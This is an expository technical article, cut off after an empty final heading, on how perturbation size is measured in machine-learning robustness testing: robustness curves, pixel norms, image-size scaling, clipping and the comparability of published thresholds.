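# Measuring the Size of a Perturbation in Robustness Testing: Rotation Angle, Pixel Distance and Measures of Environmental Change

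## What a robustness curve plots and why it needs a measure of size

Robustness testing measures how well a machine-learning model performs when its inputs change. A tester takes examples with known correct answers, alters them by increasing amounts, and records the model's error rate at each step. A robustness curve plots these error rates against the amount of change. The horizontal axis therefore needs a measure of size, and no single measure works for every kind of change. Testers measure a photograph's tilt in degrees, noise in pixel values and fog in metres of visibility. The choice of measure can affect which of two models looks more robust.

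Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, ran such a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared two neural networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which the network learns from training images that a search procedure has altered to provoke mistakes. For each of four noise limits, they made 100 copies of each test photograph and randomly shifted the colour values by no more than that limit, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

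| Largest shift in a colour value | Ordinary training: error, all photographs | Adversarial training: error, all photographs | Ordinary training: error, photographs first classified correctly | Adversarial training: error, photographs first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 16.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 7.4% | 16.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.08 | 27.7% | 17.9% | 23.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 41.5% | 19.0% | 38.4% | 3.4% |
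| 0.12 | 55.4% | 20.5% | 52.9% | 5.2% |

The two right-hand columns give the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report under noise. The two left-hand columns are those accuracies multiplied by each network's accuracy on unchanged photographs (94.85% and 83.83%), so a photograph that the network got wrong without noise counts as an error at every noise level.

The ordinary network does well on unshifted photographs, but its accuracy falls quickly as the shift grows. The adversarially trained network does badly from the start and gets only slightly worse. At a shift of 0.03, which network does better depends on which photographs are counted. The ordinary network makes fewer than half as many errors over all photographs, but the adversarially trained network does better when each is judged only on the photographs it classified correctly before the shift.

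A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to an input, or to the scene the input records, in order to test a model. Perturbation size measures how large the change is. In this case, it is the largest permitted shift in a colour value. A threshold, written ε, is a single perturbation size up to which a model has to be correct. Much published work reports thresholds but no curve. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one threshold, which is equivalent to a single row of the table.

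### The robustness curve and the margin curve

The formal definition comes from Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct class, with the pair (x, y) drawn from some distribution P. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two inputs. The robustness curve is

R(ε) = P( some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y ),

the share of examples for which some input within distance ε gets the wrong class. The margin curve replaces the correct class with the classifier's own first answer:

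M(ε) = P( some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ f(x) ).

This curve gives the share of examples whose prediction changes somewhere within distance ε, whether or not that prediction was right. Göpfert and colleagues stated both definitions in terms of norms, which are lengths computed from the difference between two inputs. Risse and colleagues restated the robustness curve for any distance function, so its axis can show something other than pixel differences.

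At ε = 0 the only input within reach is x itself, so R(0) is the classifier's ordinary error rate and M(0) is zero. Neither curve can fall as ε grows, because every input within a small distance is also within a larger one. An example that the classifier gets right starts counting towards both curves at the same ε. An example that it gets wrong counts towards R from the start, but towards M only once ε is large enough for the prediction to change. M therefore never rises above R, and the gap between them is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong and whose prediction stays the same under every perturbation up to size ε.

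In a hypothetical test, a model classifies nine of ten images correctly. Its predictions for three of those nine change at distance 0.02, and for the other six at 0.05. Its prediction for the tenth image, which is wrong from the start, changes at 0.04. R starts at 10%, rises to 40% at 0.02 and reaches 100% at 0.05. M starts at zero, rises to 30% at 0.02 and 40% at 0.04, and equals R from that distance on.

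Like the margin curve, the right-hand columns of the CIFAR-10 table begin at zero, but they leave out the photographs that a network misclassifies before any change. Zhang and colleagues defend this on the ground that a network deserves no credit for keeping a wrong answer. The argument is sound, but a reader who sees only those columns cannot tell that one network misclassifies 16% of unchanged photographs, which a curve starting at the ordinary error rate would show.

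Researchers compute R by finding, for each example, the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, which is zero if the classifier is already wrong. R(ε) is then the share of examples for which this size is at most ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots the complement, accuracy, against perturbation size, so its curves fall where R rises.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

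Both formal curves depend on whether any damaging input exists within ε, so they describe worst-case perturbations, the most damaging within a given size. The tester has to search for these separately for each input. With random perturbations, such as the noise in the CIFAR-10 test, the tester draws them without regard to the model and measures how often they do damage. The term "robustness curve" covers both kinds. For instance, Levene and Harris (2026) use it for random noise in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, with mean squared error as the measure of performance.

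The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. Under random shifts of up to 0.03, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still correctly classified 97.6% of the noisy copies of photographs it had first classified correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of worst-case searches, it classified no photographs correctly, while the adversarially trained network classified 46.3% correctly. Damaging perturbations can exist for every photograph and still be so rare that random sampling almost never produces them.

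The result of a random test also depends on the distribution from which the tester draws the perturbations. At a nominal size of 0.12, the ordinary network's accuracy on photographs it had originally classified correctly was 47.1% when Zhang and colleagues drew the shifts uniformly, 30.6% with Gaussian noise and 29.8% with Laplace noise. Anyone plotting a curve for random perturbations should therefore report the distribution as well as the size.

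Averages also don't show whether the errors are spread across many inputs or concentrated in a few. One way to check is to count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly in nearly every draw. At size 0.03, 89.8% of the ordinary network's photographs kept the right answer in at least 99% of their noisy copies, fewer than the average of 97.6% might suggest.

Worst-case tests have a different weakness. The search may miss the smallest damaging perturbation, so the measured curve can overstate a model's robustness but never understate it. Scionis and colleagues tested one model trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at a Euclidean size of 3.0. Its accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under their own set of attacks, which used up to 12,000 passes through the model per image. Two worst-case curves are therefore comparable only if the searches behind them were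 about equally thorough. The same researchers note an exception when a model already scores below a rival that was searched more thoroughly, because further searching cannot raise the model's score.

Researchers disagree about whether to prefer worst-case or random tests. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for models in benign surroundings, where nobody is trying to deceive them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises running worst-case tests even where an adversary is unlikely, because they may expose vulnerabilities that random draws miss. Part of the disagreement is about what "random" means. Independent noise on every pixel represents some sensor faults reasonably well, but it is a poor model of rain or a low sun, which change many pixels together in a patterned way. A good score under such noise is therefore weak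 evidence that a model can handle these conditions, even when there is no adversary.

### The Lincoln Laboratory recommendations

Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) wrote *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US government, for officials who evaluate AI systems for the Department of Defense. They recommend plotting performance against perturbation size for both average and worst-case perturbations. They also want the department to encourage such curves, require them where appropriate, and favour models that tolerate larger perturbations before performance drops below the level the task demands, even if those models make somewhat more errors on unchanged data.

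For the CIFAR-10 networks under noise, the result of applying the rule depends on the error rate the task tolerates. If the task tolerates 20% errors, the ordinary network fails at a perturbation size between 0.03 and 0.08 and the adversarially trained one between 0.10 and 0.12, so the adversarially trained network is the better choice. If the task tolerates only 10%, the adversarially trained network fails even without perturbation.

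Brown and colleagues also separate changes to the recorded data from changes to the real scene. In their example of a speech system, a tester can add Gaussian noise to a recording or have a person repeat the same phrase while the background noise in the room varies. Changing the recording is usually easier and cheaper, but the amount of added noise may be hard to relate to actual conditions in the room, so they advise also testing against real changes whenever possible.

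The guidance on measuring size takes up a single paragraph. The size of an image rotation is its angle. For changes to pixels, a common choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squared differences. For changes to the real scene, evaluators may need to design specialised measures, and the guidance doesn't specify how. Evaluators can read an angle from the software that rotated the image, and they can compute the Euclidean norm from any two images of the same format. To measure fog or rain, they must first decide which property of the scene matters.

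### What a distance has to satisfy

The formal curve assumes a distance, and mathematicians attach precise conditions to the word. A distance d is never negative, and it has three further properties:

- d(x, x′) = 0 only when x and x′ are identical.
- d(x, x′) = d(x′, x), which is called symmetry.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z), the triangle inequality: a detour is never shorter than the direct way.

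Each property of a metric has a use in robustness testing. Different images must be a positive distance apart, because otherwise R(0) could exceed the ordinary error rate. Symmetry makes the distance between two images the same whichever one is the original. The triangle inequality limits the total size of successive perturbations to the sum of their sizes. It also allows a result for one input to be extended to nearby inputs. If a prediction is constant within ε of x, it is also constant within ε − a of any image at distance a < ε from x.

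Many tests use a setting in place of a distance. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a perturbation as a function P(x, k), where x is an image and k is a parameter of the operation, such as the quality factor of JPEG compression. The parameter k doesn't necessarily measure how far apart the original and perturbed images are. Blurring a uniformly grey picture, for example, leaves it unchanged at any strength. A distance is also the same in both directions, but this property has no meaning for the JPEG quality factor, because no value of it turns a heavily compressed photograph back into the original. A higher quality factor also means a smaller change, the reverse of a distance. Fog has two parameters in their description, density and frequency, so the tester must fix one of them to get a single axis.

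Many benchmarks grade the strength of a corruption on a scale of severity levels from 1 to 5. These levels can label the axis of a useful plot, provided a higher level means a stronger effect. But level 4 need not be twice as strong as level 2, so the levels don't support arithmetic.

### Which comparisons the axis supports

Two models tested with the same perturbation on the same data can be plotted on the same axis. At each size both face the same conditions, so the model with the lower error does better. Squaring every size, or converting degrees to radians, stretches the plot but doesn't change the order of the models at each point. It can change rankings based on the area under a curve, such as the ranking index of Scionis and colleagues, because stretching part of the axis gives that part more weight. Replacing one distance with another can also change the order of the models, because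 it changes which images count as near. One CIFAR-10 model ranks first of twenty on that index when size means the largest change to any pixel value, but sixteenth when size means the Euclidean norm.

Comparing two types of perturbation requires a common measure of size, because ten degrees of rotation is neither more nor less than a pixel shift of 0.03. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two networks on microscope images of bowel tissue under six corruptions. The networks scored 40.2% and 40.7% under motion blur and 77.0% and 76.9% under altered colour saturation, and the researchers concluded that blur is much the harder condition. They may be right, but the result depends on how much they blurred the images and changed the saturation, and a gentler blur would probably have narrowed the gap. Their comparison of the two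 networks under defocus, 66.0% against 72.3%, doesn't have this problem because both networks were tested on the same images.

The same perturbation size can mean different things on different datasets. For adversarial training, Zhang, Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, but only 8/255, or about 0.03, on their other image sets, because they regard the digits as the easier task. By that standard, a change of 0.1 is a mild test on MNIST but a severe one on the photographs in CIFAR-10. To judge whether withstanding it is a greater achievement on one dataset than on the other, one needs to know how far apart the classes lie in each.

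## The Euclidean norm and other pixel norms

When a perturbation changes pixel values, testers usually measure its size with a pixel norm. A colour photograph is a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it has 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the original values from the perturbed ones gives a list of differences, δ1 to δd, where d is the number of values. Four norms turn this list into a single number:

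- ℓ0 is the number of values that differ at all.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute differences, |δ1| + … + |δd|.
- ℓ2, the Euclidean norm, is √(δ1² + … + δd²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute difference.

ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ belong to one family, ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δi|^p)^(1/p), in which ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. ℓ0 isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every difference leaves it unchanged, but it still satisfies the conditions for a distance.

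Different norms can rank the same two changes differently by size. Suppose a tester brightens a CIFAR-10 photograph by adding 8/255, about 0.031, to every value. In another copy, the tester changes only one value, from 0 to 1.

| Norm | 8/255 added to every value | One value changed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

The brightening is the larger change under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, but 32 times smaller under ℓ∞. The appropriate norm depends on the fault the tester has in mind. An ℓ∞ threshold allows a small change to every value but rules out a large change to any of them. An ℓ0 threshold allows large changes to a few values, such as those caused by dead pixels in a camera sensor.

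Changes with the same Euclidean norm can look very different and need not be equally visible. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1, which gives an ℓ2 size of √3, or 1.73, almost the same as brightening the whole photograph by 8/255. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020) shows a photograph with noise all over it beside a copy with a single patch, two changes that have the same ℓ2 size but look nothing alike.

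### Image size

Classifiers for ImageNet typically take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values. Brightening such an image by 8/255 looks much the same as brightening a 32 by 32 image by that amount, and the ℓ∞ size of the change is still 0.031. But its ℓ2 size is 12.2 instead of 1.74, and its ℓ1 size is 4,722 instead of 96. When all d values change by the same amount a, the ℓ2 size is a√d and the ℓ1 size is ad. The larger image has 49 times as many values, so the ℓ2 size is 7 times as large and the ℓ1 size is 49 times as large.

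Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, therefore let the threshold depend on both the norm p and the image size d: ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p). This keeps the ratio of the image's ℓ2 length to the perturbation's the same, on average, across norms and image sizes. The rule can also be used to convert published thresholds from one norm to another. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) gives an ℓ2 size of about 5 (4.6 before rounding) for an ℓ∞ limit of 3/255 at 224 by 224 pixels. This is the largest ℓ2 size the limit permits, and a perturbation that leaves some values unchanged is smaller.

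A fixed ℓ2 threshold allows more change per pixel value in small images than in large ones. *MANI-Pure* (2025), which presents a method for cleaning perturbed images before classification, uses an ℓ2 threshold of 0.5 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size changes each value by 2.3/255 in a CIFAR-10 image, but by only 0.3/255 in a 256 by 256 image, the size used by the method's ImageNet model. The ImageNet test therefore allows about an eighth as much change per value, so the accuracies on the two datasets don't come from equally hard tests.

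Dividing the ℓ2 size by √d removes this dependence and gives the root-mean-square (RMS) difference, which is 0.031 for the brightening at either resolution. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, measured distortion this way. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, perturbations found by search, with an average RMS of 0.058, made a small neural network misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with an RMS of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network. For a network trained on ImageNet, the perturbations found by search had an average RMS of 0.0065, about a ninth of the MNIST figure. Comparing raw ℓ2 sizes would have mixed this difference with the difference in image size.

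Engineers often express RMS as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 1, PSNR = −20 · log10(RMS). The brightening has a PSNR of 30.1 decibels, and halving the brightening would add about 6 decibels. PSNR is awkward as the horizontal axis of a robustness curve because it falls as the perturbation grows and is infinite for an unchanged image. Converting it back to RMS solves both problems.

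RMS is most useful for changes that cover the whole image. Changing a single value by 1 gives an RMS of 0.018 in a CIFAR-10 photograph but 0.0026 in a 224 by 224 image. For specks of fixed size, the number of affected values is a more useful measure.

### Scales, normalisation and clipping

Published sizes also depend on conventions that authors don't always state. On a scale from 0 to 255, the brightening of a CIFAR-10 photograph has an ℓ∞ size of 8, an ℓ2 size of 443 and an ℓ1 size of 24,576. Only the ℓ0 size doesn't depend on the scale. Even one program can report distances on two scales. According to *Robustness metrics*, a documentation page for a robustness-testing package, the package divides its average ℓ2 distance by 255 for images on the larger scale, but doesn't divide the distances it lists for individual images. A user who averages the list therefore gets 255 times the reported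 average.

The same name can also refer to different quantities. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses "ℓ2" for a root-mean-square distortion "normalized by the total number of pixels". On CIFAR-10, a reported 0.01 would be a Euclidean norm of 0.55 if the divisor is the number of values (3,072), or 0.32 if it is the number of pixels (1,024). Similarly, ℓ0 can count either values or pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives 360 as the usual ℓ0 threshold on CIFAR-10, which means 120 pixels with three values each.

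Many networks first normalise their inputs by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the image becomes 32/255 after normalisation. A tester who applies the 8/255 limit to the normalised values therefore allows a change of only 2/255 in the image, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Stating where the limit applies can prevent this mistake. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, specifies a limit of 2/255 "in pixel space".

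If adding noise pushes a value above 1 or below 0, the software clips it to the valid range, which makes the perturbation smaller than intended. Suppose an image has only two values, 0.9 and 0.5, and a tester wants to raise both equally with a total ℓ2 size of 0.3. Each should rise by 0.212, but the first can rise by only 0.1, so the actual size is 0.235.

Scaling up the perturbation makes up for the loss but causes more clipping, so testers used to find the right scale by trial and error. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) gives an exact solution. As the scale η rises, each value's contribution to the squared size grows in proportion to η² until the value reaches the edge of the range, and then stays constant. The total is therefore a series of straight segments when plotted against η². The algorithm sorts the points at which values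 reach the edge, finds the segment that contains the target size and solves for η. In the two-value example, the first value contributes 0.1² = 0.01, so the second must contribute 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, which requires it to rise by 0.283.

### Distance to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, it is possible to calculate exactly how the choice of norm affects the robustness curve. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and chooses the class by the sign of the score w·x + b. A perturbation changes the answer if it moves the score past zero, a shift of m = |w·x + b|. The most efficient way to do so depends on the norm:

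- Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the best perturbation moves every value by ε in the harmful direction. The score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖1.
- Under an ℓ1 limit, it puts the whole change into the value with the largest weight, and the score shifts by ε‖w‖∞.
- Under an ℓ2 limit, it changes each value in proportion to its weight, and the score shifts by ε‖w‖2.

Setting each shift equal to m gives a distance from the input to the boundary of m/‖w‖1 in ℓ∞, m/‖w‖∞ in ℓ1 and m/‖w‖2 in ℓ2. No smaller perturbation can reach the boundary, because |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖p · ‖w‖q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1 (Hölder's inequality).

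With weights of 3 and 4, for example, the three norms of w are 7 (ℓ1), 5 (ℓ2) and 4 (ℓ∞). An input with m = 1 lies at a distance of 0.14 from the boundary in ℓ∞, 0.20 in ℓ2 and 0.25 in ℓ1. For any other input, m changes but the weights don't, so the three distances keep the same proportions. Changing the norm therefore only stretches or compresses the horizontal axis of the curve. Göpfert and colleagues proved this for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and Risse and colleagues extended the proof to every p from 1 upwards:

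R_p1(ε) = R_p2(cε), with c = ‖w‖q1 / ‖w‖q2,

where each q is the partner of its p in Hölder's inequality.

The stretch factor depends on how the classifier spreads its weights across the input values. If it relies on a single value, the distances in all three norms are equal. If it weights all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph equally, every ℓ2 distance is √3072 (about 55) times the ℓ∞ distance.

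Two linear classifiers can have different stretch factors, so their curves may cross in one norm and not in another. Risse and colleagues show such a case in a diagram, and the following numerical example is another. Classifier A chooses the class by the sign of x1, and classifier B by the sign of x1 + x2. The points (2, 0) and (4, 2) are equally common and both belong to the positive class.

| Distance to the boundary | (2, 0) | (4, 2) |
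|---|---|---|
| A, ℓ∞ | 2 | 4 |
| B, ℓ∞ | 1 | 3 |
| A, ℓ2 | 2 | 4 |
| B, ℓ2 | 1.41 | 4.24 |

In ℓ∞, A's error is no higher than B's at every perturbation size. In ℓ2, A does better between 1.41 and 2, where B misclassifies one of the two points and A misclassifies neither. But between 4 and 4.24, A misclassifies both points and B only one. A tester using ℓ∞ would therefore prefer A, while one using ℓ2 would have to decide which sizes matter.

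### Gaussian noise as a Euclidean size

Testers usually describe Gaussian noise by its standard deviation σ, which they can convert to an ℓ2 size. Each of the d differences has an expected square of σ², so the squared length is about dσ² and the ℓ2 size is about σ√d. For σ = 0.1, this is 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 38.8 on a 224 by 224 image. Because d is so large, the size hardly varies between draws, with a standard deviation of only about 0.07 on CIFAR-10. Clipping reduces the ℓ2 size. On the black background of an MNIST digit, it removes the negative draws, about half of the total, which reduces the noise's ℓ2 size there by a factor of about √2.

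Uniform noise between −a and a has a standard deviation of a/√3. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, uniform noise between −0.12 and 0.12 has an ℓ2 size of about 3.8, compared with 6.7 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.12. Anyone comparing noise distributions at the same nominal size should therefore say whether that size is a limit or a standard deviation.

Random noise does much less damage than a worst-case perturbation of the same ℓ2 size, and the reason is easiest to see with a linear classifier. Only the part of the noise that points along the weights moves the input towards or away from the boundary, and this part has standard deviation σ however many values the image has. For an input at ℓ2 distance D from the boundary, the probability of crossing it is Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 photograph has an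 ℓ2 size of 13.9, about 28 times the distance to the boundary, but only 2.3% of draws cross it.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses this relationship in reverse to guarantee robustness. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p > 1/2, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result. For a two-class linear classifier, this guaranteed radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the method certified correct answers out to a radius of 0.5 for 43% of CIFAR-10 images and 46% of ImageNet images, though the same radius allows only a seventh as much change per value in a 224 by 224 ImageNet image as in a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image.

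The difficulty of a given amount of noise per value also depends on resolution. Averaging each seven-by-seven block of a 224 by 224 image produces a 32 by 32 image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by seven, but leaves a uniform brightening unchanged. A network that can average neighbouring pixels should therefore tolerate more noise on a larger image. The results of Cohen and colleagues fit this explanation. At σ = 1, accuracy was almost as high on ImageNet (44%), which has 1,000 classes, as on CIFAR-10 (47%), which has ten. The networks and photographs also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

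### Curved boundaries

The stretching theorem fails for curved boundaries because the stretch factor depends on the boundary's direction, which varies along the curve. Göpfert and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁². They place every data point at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the curve, but the points' ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from it vary.

Two points show the effect. The point (0, −1) lies directly below the bottom of the parabola, at a distance of 1 in all three norms. The point (1.21, −0.46) lies opposite a part of the curve that slopes at 45 degrees, and its distance is 0.71 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 1.41 in ℓ1. If the two points are equally common, the ℓ2 curve jumps from 0 to 100% at size 1. The other two curves rise in two steps, ℓ∞ to 50% at 0.71 and 100% at 1, and ℓ1 to 50% at 1 and 100% at 1.41. Stretching the size axis therefore cannot make the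 ℓ2 curve match either of them.

Curvature doesn't always have this effect. Göpfert and colleagues found nearly identical curves in all three norms for another set of points around the same parabola. Neural networks also have curved boundaries, so a tester can't get a network's ℓ∞ curve by rescaling its ℓ2 curve and has to measure both.

### What a result in one norm implies for another

For any classifier, a result in one norm still sets limits on the results in others. Every list of d differences satisfies

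‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ ‖δ‖1 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖2 ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞.

A perturbation with an ℓ1 size of at most ε has an ℓ2 size of at most ε, and one with an ℓ2 size of at most ε has an ℓ∞ size of at most ε. At the same ε, the ℓ∞ threshold therefore permits everything the other two permit, and more. The worst-case error is at least as high in ℓ∞ as in ℓ2, and at least as high in ℓ2 as in ℓ1. Göpfert and colleagues point out that proving a model robust in ℓ∞ up to some ε also proves it robust in the other norms up to the same ε.

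This guarantee is of little practical use because the customary thresholds differ so much between norms. A proof of robustness up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to 0.031, about a sixteenth of the 0.5 that testers usually require on CIFAR-10. A proof for ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.5 covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.5/√3072, or 2.3/255. Covering ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255 would require a proof for ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.74.

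The conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ gets worse as images grow. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) reports a test on CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side. The researchers raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, in proportion to √d, and divided each certified ℓ2 radius by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius. The results supported their theory that the ℓ∞ radius is proportional to σ/√d. Certifying 8/255 at 224 by 224 pixels with the method of Cohen and colleagues would require a σ of about 3.9, even if the top class won 99.9% of the noisy copies. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would overwhelm the image.

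### Norms and thresholds in recent evaluations

Scionis and colleagues use the standard reference thresholds for AutoAttack. The columns headed "per value" show how much each value changes if a perturbation of that size is spread evenly, assuming 224 by 224 pixels for ImageNet.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 threshold | CIFAR-10, per value | ImageNet threshold | ImageNet, per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 12 | 1.0/255 | 40 | 0.07/255 |
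| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 3.0 | 2.0/255 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 |

The ℓ2 thresholds roughly follow the √d rule, which would turn 0.5 on CIFAR-10 into 3.5 on ImageNet. The corresponding rule for ℓ1 scales thresholds in proportion to d and would turn 12 into 588, but the ℓ1 thresholds don't follow it.

Most published evaluations use ℓ∞. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. Of these, 166 are on the three ℓ∞ tracks (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and ImageNet at 4/255), and the other 20 are on a CIFAR-10 track at an ℓ2 size of 0.5.

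Bunzel calls this ℓ2 threshold a weaker threat than 8/255 in ℓ∞. This is true of most models but not mathematically guaranteed, because each threshold allows changes that the other excludes. Changing one value by 0.5 satisfies only the ℓ2 threshold, and brightening the whole photograph by 8/255 satisfies only the ℓ∞ threshold. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, 18 had higher accuracy at the ℓ2 threshold than at the ℓ∞ threshold, and one scored zero at both. The remaining model, which was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, had 64.2% accuracy at the ℓ2 threshold, 66.5% at the ℓ∞ threshold and only 9.1% at the ℓ1 threshold of 12.

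Training against another norm can reverse the pattern. On the ranking index of Scionis and colleagues, a model trained against ℓ1 perturbations ranked first of twenty models in ℓ1 and third in both ℓ0 and ℓ2, but sixteenth in ℓ∞. Rankings on ImageNet varied less between norms, possibly because all ten models there had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

Thresholds for ℓ1 are the least settled. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* gives 24 as the common value on CIFAR-10, twice the AutoAttack reference. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses 2, 4 and 12 on CIFAR-10 and 10, 20 and 255 on ImageNet, depending on the model. It also adds an ℓ∞ limit, ranging from 1 down to 2/255, on how much any single value may change. Scionis and colleagues found no established benchmark for ℓ0.

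Tests of vision-language models, which match images with text, use smaller ℓ∞ thresholds. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) describes 1/255 as the usual choice in earlier work and adds tests at 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) uses 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. If a vision-language model has higher accuracy at 1/255 than a CIFAR-10 classifier has at 8/255, that is no evidence that it is more robust.

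Some evaluations now cover several sizes in each norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 models at five ℓ∞ sizes from 0.01 to 0.3, five ℓ2 sizes from 0.1 to 2.0 and four ℓ1 sizes from 1 to 10. This grid gives several points on each curve, but it doesn't establish which sizes a model should withstand. Risse and colleagues examined the customary thresholds in 2020 and knew of no published reasons for them.

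## How large is large: setting the scale from the data

The choice of threshold matters partly because a model that is more robust than another at one perturbation size is often not more robust at other sizes. Risse and colleagues tested four small CIFAR-10 networks, each trained for robustness by a different method, at three ℓ∞ sizes within the range researchers usually consider. The table gives each network's error under a worst-case search.

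| ℓ∞ size | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin regularisation plus adversarial training | Margin regularisation for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

(A robust loss penalises a provable bound on the worst-case error. Margin regularisation pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.)

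The order is different in each row. Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Its fall from third to last depends on a single percentage point, but it went from 5 points ahead of the robust loss to 19 points behind.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The best of the four networks classified 27% of photographs correctly at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that classifies 73.7% correctly at that size. But the curves of more recent models also cross. Scionis and colleagues ranked 30 robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten sizes. As the size changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking.

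Each accuracy comes from 1,000 images, so a gap of one or two points can be due to chance, and some of these changes in rank probably mean little. Others are clear. For example, at the usual ℓ2 threshold of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had 70.3% accuracy and a model trained against three norms at once had 58.9%, but the second model did better at larger sizes. In ℓ∞, only one pair of models changed places beyond the usual threshold, which suggests that most of the ℓ∞ reordering happens at smaller sizes.

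Training for a single threshold may be one reason the curves cross. Risse and colleagues found that networks trained at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) had curves that changed slope at about 0.1. They suggest that such training can move the decision boundary only just past the threshold. A network trained this way would do well in a test at 0.1, and the problem would be visible only in the rest of the curve.

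When a corruption is graded by strength, error can fall as the strength rises. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), nine vision-language models lost more accuracy on average to mild glass blur than to strong glass blur.

### Classifiers that swap places at chosen thresholds

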